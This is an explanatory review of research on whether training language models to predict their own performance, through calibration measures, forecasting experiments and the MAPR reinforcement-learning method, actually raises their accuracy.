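# Does Learning to Predict Its Own Performance Make a Language Model Perform Better?

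## What self-prediction is and what transfer would mean

A self-prediction is a language model's estimate of how well it will do, or has done, on a task. For example, a user might give a model a competition mathematics problem and ask how likely it is to solve it, and the model might answer "70%" before starting work. Researchers can train a model to make these estimates more accurate, so that it solves about 70% of the problems for which it answers "70%". They disagree about whether this training would also make the model better at solving the problems.

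Psychology gives some reason to expect a link between self-prediction and performance. Psychologists divide metacognition, the capacity to watch and regulate one's own thinking, into monitoring (judging how the work is going) and control (changing the plan in response). Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that metacognition correlates strongly with academic performance in students. But a student who realises that she does not understand a chapter can reread it. A model that estimates its chance of success more accurately has improved its monitoring, and it may well still attempt the problem exactly as before.

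### Before the attempt and after it

A forecast is a self-prediction that the model makes before it attempts the task. A self-assessment comes after the attempt and is about the answer the model has just given. A self-assessment that only labels the answer right or wrong is a self-verification. The model has to base a forecast on the problem, but it can also use its written solution in a self-assessment, including any steps that are visibly wrong.

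*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes "in-advance" from "after-the-fact" confidence and notes that in-advance confidence has been studied much less. Reasoning models, which write out long hidden working before they reply, can solve a short task entirely in that working before stating their "forecast". To get a real forecast on single-step coding tasks, Barkan and colleagues had to set the models' reasoning budget to zero.

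*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, measured both kinds. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns to answering a question correctly, before any answer is proposed. To train models to predict P(IK), the researchers sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and used the mix of right and wrong answers as the training signal. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, then predicted its results well on new trivia questions, but its probabilities were often badly off on other kinds of task.

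Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, sort the methods for getting a confidence figure from a model into three classes: reading the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, asking it to state a number, and sampling several answers to see how much they agree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that figures from different methods do not measure the same thing, so two papers that both report "confidence" may disagree only because they used different methods.

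### Scoring the answers and scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of tasks a model gets right, and it is the "performance" at issue throughout. Write $a_i = 1$ if the model's answer to task $i$ is correct and $a_i = 0$ if it is wrong. Over $N$ tasks,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i .$$

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Its pass rate on a problem is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The 70% forecast in the opening example matches the observed pass rate if the model succeeds on seven of ten attempts. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, defines the calibration of forecasts this way and points out that a model cannot compute its pass rate by itself, because somebody has to supply the correct answers. A high pass rate does not always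 indicate knowledge. In a counterexample that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for any composite number from 1 to 100 would succeed about three times in four by picking a number in that range at random.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of success. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

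$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr| .$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and 0 is the best score. ECE depends on the choice of bins (Kadavath and colleagues use ten, each with the same number of predictions), so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

Discrimination, which psychologists call sensitivity, is how well confidence separates the tasks a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, explain it without the curve: it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_1$ correct answers, $n_0$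 wrong ones, and $q_i$ for the confidence stated on task $i$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,a_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,a_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[q_i>q_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[q_i=q_j]\Bigr),$$

where the second term counts a tie as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the confidences matters. A model that states 2% on everything it gets right and 1% on everything it gets wrong has a perfect AUROC and dreadful calibration.

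The Brier score reacts to both properties. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-a_i)^2 ,$$

and lower is better; a model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability, which is why some researchers use it as a training reward.

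Now take a model that attempts ten tasks and gets six right, and vary only the confidence it states.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every task | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 on every task | 60% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 on the six right, 0.1 on the four wrong | 60% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

A constant prediction of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one task from another. Its Brier score is $(6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36)/10 = 0.24$, from six errors of 0.4 and four of 0.6. A constant 1.0 is overconfident by 0.4 and no more informative. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 are by far the most useful, although their ECE is slightly worse than that of the constant 0.6 because every task marked 0.9 succeeds and every task marked 0.1 fails. Accuracy is 60% in every row because the model solves the same six tasks.

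The same pattern appears in practice. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to state better-calibrated confidence, its expected calibration error fell by 0.57 on new questions from the subjects it had trained on. Its accuracy rose by 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

Conversely, an improvement in accuracy can look like an improvement in self-prediction. If ordinary practice lifts the accuracy of the model that states 1.0 on everything from 60% to 90%, its ECE drops from 0.4 to 0.1, although its predictions haven't changed. Ma and colleagues warn that ECE can fall in this trivial way during training. Very weak models can also seem good at self-prediction. Kadavath and colleagues saw small models earn good Brier scores on a programming test because nearly all their programs failed, which made failure easy to predict.

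Psychologists correct for this with the M-ratio, which divides a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a measure of skill at the task. A value of 1 means that confidence captures all the information that went into the answer, and a lower value means that some was lost. Liu and colleagues add that the method usually needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits multiple-choice tests better than open-ended work.

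### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the disputed evidence comes from models that learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes text that leads to correct answers more likely. Each complete sampled attempt is called a rollout. The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes replacing the reward model, a second network trained to score answers, with a simple checking function. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a reward treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike, so it doesn't depend on whether the model knows which of the two it produced.

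A reward of 1 means little without some idea of what to expect. Solving an easy problem is no news; solving one that usually defeats the model is. An older algorithm, PPO, trains another network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and scores each against the group's average. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$, the score, or advantage, is

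$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} ,$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or about $+1.73$, and each failure gets about $-0.58$. The update makes the text of the successful attempt more likely and the text of each failed attempt somewhat less likely. If three attempts had succeeded and one had failed, each success would have gotten about $+0.58$ and the failure about $-1.73$, so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in magnitude whether it is a success or a failure.

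If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the standard deviation as a measure of how much the answers disagree, which is zero when they all agree and largest when they split evenly. Groups with identical rewards are common on hard problems. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, a set of hard problems produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per training run, against 5.26 for easy ones. Some later versions change the formula. Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops the division by the standard deviation, so in the example above the successful attempt would get $+0.75$ and the three failures $-0.25$ each.

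With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO also provides an estimate of the model's pass rate on each problem, which is the number a forecast should match. The estimate is the group's mean reward, so it is crude with four rollouts and steadier with more. Kim, Jang and Yang (2025) use this estimate in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*. Alongside the usual attempts, they give the model a separate prompt that asks for its expected pass rate, and they reward it for coming close to the real one.

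### What would count as transfer

Transfer here means a gain in accuracy that self-prediction training causes and that persists when the model makes no self-prediction at test time. The cleanest test gives two copies of one model the same practice on the same problems, but adds self-prediction training for only one copy. Both then attempt new problems without reporting their confidence. If the copy with the additional training solves more of them, transfer has occurred. The equal practice matters because RLVR raises accuracy on its own, so a comparison with the untrained model would attribute gains from ordinary practice to self-prediction.

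People often conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that models that perform better also predict their own performance better. This is a correlation, and model size alone could produce it. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models had both higher accuracy and better calibration, but saw no obvious causal connection between the two.

Another claim is that training one skill improves the other. Transfer is a causal claim of this kind, and it can hold in only one direction. Practice at solving problems might improve a model's forecasts even if practice at forecasting didn't improve its solutions.

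Acting on self-predictions can give better results even when the model has learned nothing new. In the ten-task example, suppose a user discards every answer with a confidence below 0.5 from the model that states confidences of 0.9 and 0.1. The six remaining answers are all correct, so the user sees 100% accuracy, but the model still solves only six of the ten tasks.

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions. The first is that training on self-prediction improves the answers themselves. Kim and colleagues report higher accuracy from adding it to GRPO. The second is that self-prediction and performance are separate abilities. Ma and colleagues also argue that in an overconfident model the two training goals conflict and should be trained separately. The third is that self-prediction helps only when a person or program acts on the prediction, or the model uses it to decide whether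 to try again. Damani and colleagues, for example, use stated confidence to choose among several sampled answers. The second and third views are compatible, and both imply that self-prediction training won't raise accuracy when the model makes no prediction.

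## Whether stronger models predict themselves better

If predicting success and achieving it drew on the same ability, models that solve more tasks should also be better at telling which tasks they will solve. Researchers can check this without training anything, by asking existing strong and weak models for forecasts and comparing them. Some studies find that newer and larger models are no better than older and smaller ones at distinguishing the tasks they will solve from those they will fail, while others find a modest trend in favour of the stronger models. Part of the difficulty is that a model's calibration can improve as its accuracy rises, even if its predictions don't change.

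### Calibration that improves for free

A model that states 90% confidence on every task has an expected calibration error of 0.4 if it solves half of them and only 0.1 if it solves 80%. The Brier score has the same weakness. For a constant confidence $c$ and an accuracy $a$,

$$\text{Brier} = (a-c)^2 + a(1-a),$$

which gives $0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41$ at 50% accuracy and $0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17$ at 80%. Most untrained models are overconfident, so a rise in accuracy usually brings the success rate closer to what they were already claiming. A correlation between accuracy and calibration across models is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

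AUROC avoids this problem, because a constant confidence scores 0.5 at any accuracy. But AUROC can also rise while the forecasts stay the same. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 for each of five short problems and 0.6 for each of five long ones, and solves three of each. Its AUROC is 0.5. With practice, it stops making careless mistakes on the short problems and solves all five, plus the same three long ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.81 because the remaining failures are all on problems the model already rated as harder.

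### Forecasts on coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Meta (Llama). The first used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The researchers showed each model a task, told it not to solve the task yet, warned that a later failure would be very costly, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. They used a separate prompt to have the model write the code and checked whether it succeeded.

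Every model was overconfident, with an average forecast above its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so the forecasts contained some information about which tasks the model would solve. Barkan and colleagues say their AUROCs are comparable to those of Cash and colleagues, who used trivia and hand-drawn pictures. Cash and colleagues found that models distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better.

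They ranked the models in each family by a composite score from four benchmarks of coding, science and general knowledge. Overconfidence and AUROC both improved with capability among the Claude models, but neither did among the GPT and Llama models. Each Claude model was less overconfident than the one ranked below it. However, the weakest Claude models predicted their own performance poorly, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

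Claude's overconfidence may have dropped partly because its success rate rose, which, as shown above, narrows the gap between confidence and success even if confidence stays the same. Constant confidence can't raise AUROC, so the rise in AUROC is better evidence that Claude's self-prediction improved. The newest models in the experiment, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both predate 2026, so the experiment doesn't show whether this year's models follow the same pattern.

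### Learning from failure

The second experiment removes differences in accuracy from the comparison. Each model plays a contractor who receives nine BigCodeBench task offers, one at a time. For each one, it states its chance of success and accepts or declines. An accepted task earns $1 if the code passes its tests and costs $1 if it fails. Earlier offers, decisions and results stay in the conversation, so the model can learn from them.

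Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from two pools, 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, with some substitutions for the two newest models. They used all $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so every model had a 50% chance of success on each offer.

Let $h$ be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and $f$ the share of unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per offer, in dollars, is

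$$\tfrac12(h-f).$$

A perfect forecaster has $h=1$ and $f=0$ and earns 50 cents per offer. A model that accepts everything, declines everything or tosses a coin earns nothing on average. To make money, a model has to discriminate and turn some offers down.

GPT 4.1 hardly changed over the nine offers. It kept expecting success, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more at the end than at the start, with only slight gains in AUROC. Failure made these models choosier, and because they could already rank the tasks to some extent, they dropped more unsolvable tasks than solvable ones.

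All the models still forecast success more than half the time on average, despite the failures they had seen. Their decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts. For each model, the researchers found a confidence threshold, varying with the money it had made so far, that predicted nearly all of its choices. The thresholds implied some aversion to risk, which explains why a small drop in confidence could produce a large drop in accepted offers. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

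All the models solved the tasks in one pool and failed those in the other, so a model could do well here by recognising tasks that are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own particular strengths.

### Confidence during a long task

Barkan and colleagues expected a model's forecasts to improve as it worked and saw more of the problem. Their third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent (a model working through a series of tool calls) has to fix by editing a code repository. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, had 70 tool calls per issue. They estimated their chance of solving the issue after each call and once more after submitting their work.

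The Sonnet models all became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call for just four of the ten models. Among the Sonnet models, AUROC rose over the first few calls and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence first rose quickly on the issues they would go on to fix, which separated those issues from the rest, but later it rose slowly on the rest too. For several Sonnet models, AUROC recovered at the final prompt, which was about the work they had just submitted.

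The reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and sometimes did worse. This surprised the researchers, who had expected reasoning training to encourage a model to notice when it was going wrong. However, RLVR tends to increase overconfidence.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found an even wider gap, with some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicting success on 77%. Forecasts made before the attempt also distinguished successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work did, even though the review had strictly more information. Calibration was best when the prompt presented the review as a search for bugs. If rewording a prompt can change calibration that much, a comparison between models partly measures how each responds to one wording.

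### Ratings of difficulty and of skill

The weakest result comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* They had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and both halves of the SAT, the American college admission test. They then checked whether each model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong. The AUROC was near 0.55 for most models, barely above chance, and Li and colleagues conclude that models cannot predict their own limitations.

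That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. The prompts included the correct answer and asked how hard the question would be for students, so no model predicted its own success. A model could correctly expect to solve a question, rate it as hard for students, and get a lower AUROC as a result.

In the same results, more accurate models clearly tended to predict their own errors better. The two Llama 2 models, with average accuracies of 43% and 48%, had AUROCs of 0.50, and GPT-5, at 95%, had the highest at 0.67. Across the 21 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.8, and it stays above 0.8 without those three. GPT-5's ratings tracked the students' difficulties less closely than GPT-4.1's did (a rank correlation of 0.34 against 0.44) but tracked its own errors more closely (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.57), so they may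 partly reflect which questions are hard for GPT-5 itself. However, the evidence is thin because GPT-5 makes so few mistakes. It got only about 32 of the 1,338 SAT reading and writing questions wrong.

Models are also poor at rating their skill at a whole kind of task. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave four models rows from 31 tables of data and asked for the probability of an outcome, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Each model first read a description of the task and rated how well it would do, on a scale from 1 to 5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a direct estimate of its score. The smaller models' ratings did not correlate with their results. Those of GPT-4o, the strongest model, showed some correlation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the ability to anticipate performance grows with baseline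 ability, but four models is a small sample from which to infer a trend.

A task description may also leave out most of what determines a model's score. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict different columns of the same tables, differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in its scores. The rest came from differences between columns of the same table, so knowing that a task concerned medicine or finance did little to help predict the score. The spread of a model's predicted probabilities across rows was a better guide, even for GPT-4o. A model that gives nearly every row the same probability has probably found little useful information in them.

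Ren and colleagues report another correlation that looks like self-knowledge but is at least partly built into how they measured confidence. On tasks where a model predicted outcomes well, its confidence also better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The predicted probability was the model's answer, and its distance from 50% was its confidence. If the probabilities contain no information about the outcome, their distance from 50% can't contain much about the model's errors either.

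### Confidence shown in choices

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tests whether models can detect their own uncertainty without asking them for a number. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees how a simulated teammate does on 50 questions. For each new question, the model then chooses whether to answer or hand the question to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

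Ackerman tested 17 models and compared their choices with their earlier results on the same questions, controlling for visible signs of difficulty. The link was weak, with partial correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 at best, and varied between question sets. Models also relied heavily on those visible signs, sometimes instead of any internal signal. But newer and more capable models did better, with a significant trend over release date.

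Ackerman's result is the strongest evidence here against Barkan and colleagues' finding that stronger GPT and Llama models don't predict themselves better. Both results can be right, because Barkan and colleagues looked for trends in stated forecasts on code within one developer's models at a time, while Ackerman looked at choices on scientific and factual questions across developers. A weak relationship is also much easier to see across a wide range of ability, such as the 43% to 95% accuracy of Li and colleagues' models, than among a few recent models of similar strength.

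### From correlation to cause

A strong correlation across models wouldn't show that training one skill improves the other. Larger size could improve problem-solving and forecasting separately, and so could the changes in data and later training that typically come with a newer model. Ackerman found signs of this in a second game. He told a model that its previous answer, which it could no longer see, was wrong and asked for a different one. Only three models managed this on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies couldn't explain. All three were from OpenAI, and one was the small GPT-4o mini. He attributes the pattern largely to how developers train their models after the initial stage of learning from text. He also found that some models were biased against delegating, which would make them look worse at judging themselves than they are.

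The same doubt applies to the Claude trend. Successive Claude models became better at both coding and forecasting, but the comparison doesn't show whether one improvement led to the other or Anthropic made changes that improved both. Experiments that train one skill and then measure the other provide better evidence. In those experiments, training a model to generate answers does little to improve its self-verification.

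A lack of correlation would not rule out transfer either, because the GPT and Llama models were tested without self-prediction training and might solve more problems after receiving it.

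## Training a model to forecast its results before solving

The best evidence that learning to forecast helps a model solve problems comes from MAPR (Meta-Awareness via Predictive Reward), a training method that adds forecasting practice to GRPO. Kim and colleagues first posted it in October 2025 under the name MASA and revised it in 2026. A model trained with MAPR gets more answers right on new mathematics problems than one trained with GRPO alone, without being asked for a forecast. The gain is large for the smallest model they tested, but the evidence that better forecasting causes it is weak.

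### How MAPR works

The model gets each training problem with two prompts. For the solution prompt, it writes 16 solutions, working through the problem and giving an answer each time, as in ordinary GRPO. For the forecast prompt, it writes eight forecasts and isn't graded on an answer. Each forecast predicts the model's pass rate (as a whole number from 0 to 8, which the program divides by 8), the length of a correct solution in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the mathematical concepts the solution will need.

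The forecasts are checked against the 16 solutions. A program marks each solution right or wrong, calculates the pass rate, measures the length of the correct solutions, and searches all 16 for the predicted concepts. The only label this requires is the correct answer to the problem, which GRPO needs anyway.

If $p$ is the observed pass rate and $\hat p$ the forecast, the pass-rate reward is

$$r_{\text{pass}} = 0.01^{|p-\hat p|} .$$

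Suppose 12 of the 16 solutions are correct, so $p = 0.75$. A forecast of 0.75 earns 1, and a forecast of 0.50 earns 0.32. A forecast of 0.70 would earn 0.79, but the model has to answer in eighths, so the closest wrong forecasts are 0.625 and 0.875, which earn 0.56 each.

Unlike the Brier score, this reward encourages an unsure model to forecast the most likely pass rate rather than an average of the possible ones. If a problem's pass rate is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a forecast of 0.5 will be off by 0.5 and earn 0.1. A forecast of 0 or 1 will earn 1 half the time and 0.01 the other half, or about 0.5 on average.

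The length reward is 1 if the predicted length falls between the lengths of the shortest and longest correct solutions, and 0 otherwise. In the published code, it has to fall strictly between them, so the reward is always 0 when a problem has fewer than two correct solutions. The concept reward is the share of predicted concepts that appear in more correct solutions than incorrect ones. Concepts that appear in the problem statement don't count, so the model can't get a reward by copying them.

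The total reward is the average of the three rewards. If the correct solutions in the example above run from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a forecast with a pass rate of 0.625, a length of 3,000 tokens and two concepts, one of which appears more often in the correct solutions, has a total reward of $(0.56 + 1 + 0.5)/3$, or about 0.69. MAPR then compares this total with those of the other seven forecasts for the same problem, as GRPO does with solutions, and makes the text of the better forecasts more likely.

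Training rewards forecasts and solutions separately. A solution gets no reward for matching its forecast, so the model isn't rewarded for failing on problems it predicted it would fail. But both rewards are used to train the same network, so learning to forecast could still affect how the model solves problems.

The prompt requires detailed step-by-step reasoning before the forecast numbers. In the first version of the paper, the average forecast was 2,293 tokens long, compared with 6,251 for a solution. That is long enough for the model to work through part of the problem, so some of the apparent forecasting practice may be extra practice at mathematics.

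### Results against ordinary GRPO

Kim and colleagues trained the base versions of three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Each run made one pass through DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, in 314 steps of 128 problems. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, sampling 32 answers to every question. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, in per cent. "Any of 8" is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

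| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, MAPR | Gain in points | Any of 8, GRPO | Any of 8, MAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 7.0 | 59.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 55.7 | 4.5 | 69.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.8 | 60.6 | 3.8 | 72.6 | 76.2 |

The last two columns matter because a model can raise its accuracy just by becoming more reliable on problems it already sometimes solves. Here the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose about as much as accuracy did, so MAPR also increased the number of problems the model could solve.

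The percentages in the abstract make the gains sound bigger than they are. The 83% improvement it reports for the 4B model on AIME25, a 30-question competition paper, is a rise from 11.8% to 21.6%, or about three more questions answered correctly. The abstract understates that model's average gain, however, giving it as 13.04% when the table shows a rise from 42.49 to 49.48, a relative gain of 16.5%.

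MAPR did not improve accuracy on every benchmark. On Minerva, one of the six, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 42.3% to 41.1%, although its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose. The 14B model gained only 1.2 points on MATH500, where GRPO had already reached 88.7%. Kim and colleagues found smaller gains on Llama models and Google's Gemma models than on Qwen3.

Outside mathematics, the 14B model beat the GRPO model on all 13 benchmarks tested, which covered logic, science and coding. Luck in sampling the answers is unlikely to explain this, but the gains were small, averaging 1.1 points in logic, 1.1 in science and 0.6 in coding.

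MAPR also worked with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards any group of solutions with identical rewards. In the first version of the paper, adding forecasts to DAPO raised the 8B model's average from 46.0% to 48.6%, with a gain on each of the six benchmarks. Better filtering can't explain that gain, because DAPO already discards the uninformative problems.

MAPR writes eight forecasts per problem on top of the 16 solutions, so any advantage over GRPO at the same number of steps could come from the extra computing. Kim and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against hours of training, and MAPR is more accurate than GRPO at equal time. This is close to the cleanest test of transfer, but it doesn't show whether forecasting itself helps. Another task that made the model reason about the same problems for as long might have worked as well.

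The paper's margins of error measure how much the score varies over 32 samplings from one trained model. The AIME25 gain is far too large to be noise of that kind. But the margins don't measure how much the score would change if someone repeated the training, and reinforcement learning runs can differ a good deal.

### Does better forecasting cause the gain?

Kim and colleagues claim that prediction "directly drives performance gain". In their plain-language summary for ICML, a machine learning conference, they make the weaker claim that learning to predict "can improve model performance". They base the stronger claim on an analysis of checkpoints, copies of the model saved every 20 steps during training. For each test question, they paired checkpoints and compared the change in accuracy with the change in forecast reward and with the number of training steps in between. Accuracy rose more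 steeply with forecast reward than with training steps.

This is a correlation, and some of it is built into the reward. Suppose a concept appears in every solution, right or wrong. When the model solves 6 of 16 attempts, the concept appears in 6 correct solutions and 10 incorrect ones, so predicting it gets no reward. Once the model solves 10 of 16, the same prediction gets the full reward. Similarly, the length reward is always zero when the model has at most one correct solution, and the target range tends to widen as the number of correct solutions grows. Anything that makes the model better at mathematics will therefore raise its forecast reward, even if its predictions stay the same.

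The analysis also uses only the size of the change in forecast reward and ignores its direction. If forecasts got worse between two checkpoints, that pair counts the same as one where they improved by the same amount.

The same problem affects the attempt to find out which kind of prediction matters most. In the first version of the paper, the researchers regressed gains in accuracy on the concept score, the pass-rate score, the length score and the training step. They added these variables in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. The concept score accounted for over two-thirds of the explained variation, pass rate and length had smaller shares, and the training step had almost none. But a rise in accuracy can turn a zero into full marks most easily in the concept score, so it would probably have had a large share in any case.

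Taken at face value, the regression weakens the claim that self-prediction improves performance. Of the three predictions, only the pass rate estimates how well the model will do. Naming the concepts a problem requires is closer to planning a solution.

The timing of changes during training suggests that better forecasts may have raised accuracy, but it doesn't establish this. A model trained with GRPO alone kept forecasting pass rates above 0.8 while its true pass rate was much lower. MAPR's forecasts started out just as overconfident, dropped sharply until about step 80, and then matched the true rate. Its accuracy climbed fastest between steps 80 and 120, and its predicted lengths, which had been too short, jumped in the same period. The model may instead have learned to write longer and better solutions around then, which would have made its results easier to predict.

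In the most informative test, Kim and colleagues changed the forecast reward by replacing the base of 0.01 in the pass-rate formula with 0.005, which punishes errors slightly more. A forecast that is off by one eighth then earns 0.52 instead of 0.56, and one that is off by a quarter earns 0.27 instead of 0.32. With this change, the 4B model's average fell from 49.5% to 43.7%, which eliminated nearly all of its gain over GRPO (42.5%).

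It is unclear why such a small adjustment would matter so much. The method may be that sensitive, in which case anyone using it would have to tune the reward carefully for each new model. Or results may vary widely between training runs, in which case the original seven-point gain could be partly luck. Repeating each setting several times with different random seeds would show which explanation is right. Until someone does this, the 4B result is the least trustworthy in the paper, even though it is the most impressive. The 8B and 14B models also improved, but by less.

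### Predicted concepts as hints

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the predicted concepts are useful for solving problems. They appended the concepts to the problem statement as a hint, with a note that the problem could be solved using them. A model trained with GRPO alone did better with the hints, but the 8B MAPR model averaged 55.65% with them and 55.71% without.

This result may reflect transfer from forecasting to solving. The concepts help a model that never practised predicting them but add nothing for the MAPR model, which did, perhaps because it already uses the right concepts when it starts solving. However, the result could also arise because stronger solvers benefit less from hints of any kind.

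The first version of the paper looked for evidence of this route in the solutions. The researchers sorted concepts into those that had appeared more often in correct solutions at earlier steps and those that had appeared more often in incorrect ones. As training went on, the first group became more common in correct solutions, while the second became rarer there and more common in incorrect ones. This pattern would be expected if the model were learning from the concept rewards, but GRPO pushes in the same direction without any forecasts, because it too makes the text of correct solutions more likely.

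The hints aren't self-knowledge. When the researchers adapted the prompt to coding, without further training, the model suggested a sliding window and a hash map for finding the longest equal subarray, which any competent programmer could suggest to someone else. Similarly, *Metacognition as Reward* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for naming the knowledge a problem requires, but it checks the model's list against annotations prepared in advance. Its target is therefore the same for every model, unlike MAPR's, which depends on what the model's own solutions contain.

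### Skipping problems and stopping early

A second version of the method, MAPR-efficient, trains exactly as MAPR does for a set number of steps. After that, the model makes its forecasts first, and the training program uses them to decide which solutions are worth generating.

*Predictive gating* skips problems that look trivial or impossible. If the eight forecasts closely agree and their average is 0 or 1, the program drops the problem before the model writes any solutions. The model would learn nothing from such a problem under GRPO anyway. DAPO also discards these problems, but only after the model has written all its solutions. At the average lengths in the first version of the paper, 16 solutions come to about 100,000 tokens and eight forecasts to about 18,000, so a correct skip saves most of the tokens a problem would otherwise use. The program never reconsiders a dropped problem,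 even though the model may later become able to solve it.

*Length cutoff* stops a solution once it exceeds its predicted length by a set margin. The model learned to predict the length of correct solutions, so a solution that runs much longer is probably wrong.

In the first version of the paper, these two measures cut training of the 8B model from 52.5 hours to 34.9. Gating removed about 37% of problems on average. Mean accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 55.7%, and the losses were on the two hardest. In the revised paper, MAPR-efficient reaches the GRPO model's accuracy 1.28 times faster than GRPO does.

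The forecasts used for gating were not very good, at least at first. Kim and colleagues measured them with the F1 score, which combines the share of skipped problems that were uninformative with the share of uninformative problems that the program skipped. A perfect score is 1. Gating scored 0.41, or 0.49 when the model had first studied expert examples of forecasting. Length cutoff scored 0.73 and 0.84, respectively. The researchers therefore waited until step 120 to turn either on. But in the revised paper, gating from step 0 does as well as gating that starts later, which is surprising if the benefit depends on the model having learned to forecast.

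A model may not need to predict its own results to get better-chosen practice problems. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small separate model to predict, from earlier results, how hard each problem will be for the large model being trained. Its predictions became informative within a few training steps and kept improving as results accumulated. Choosing problems this way gave a higher share of useful ones than choosing at random.

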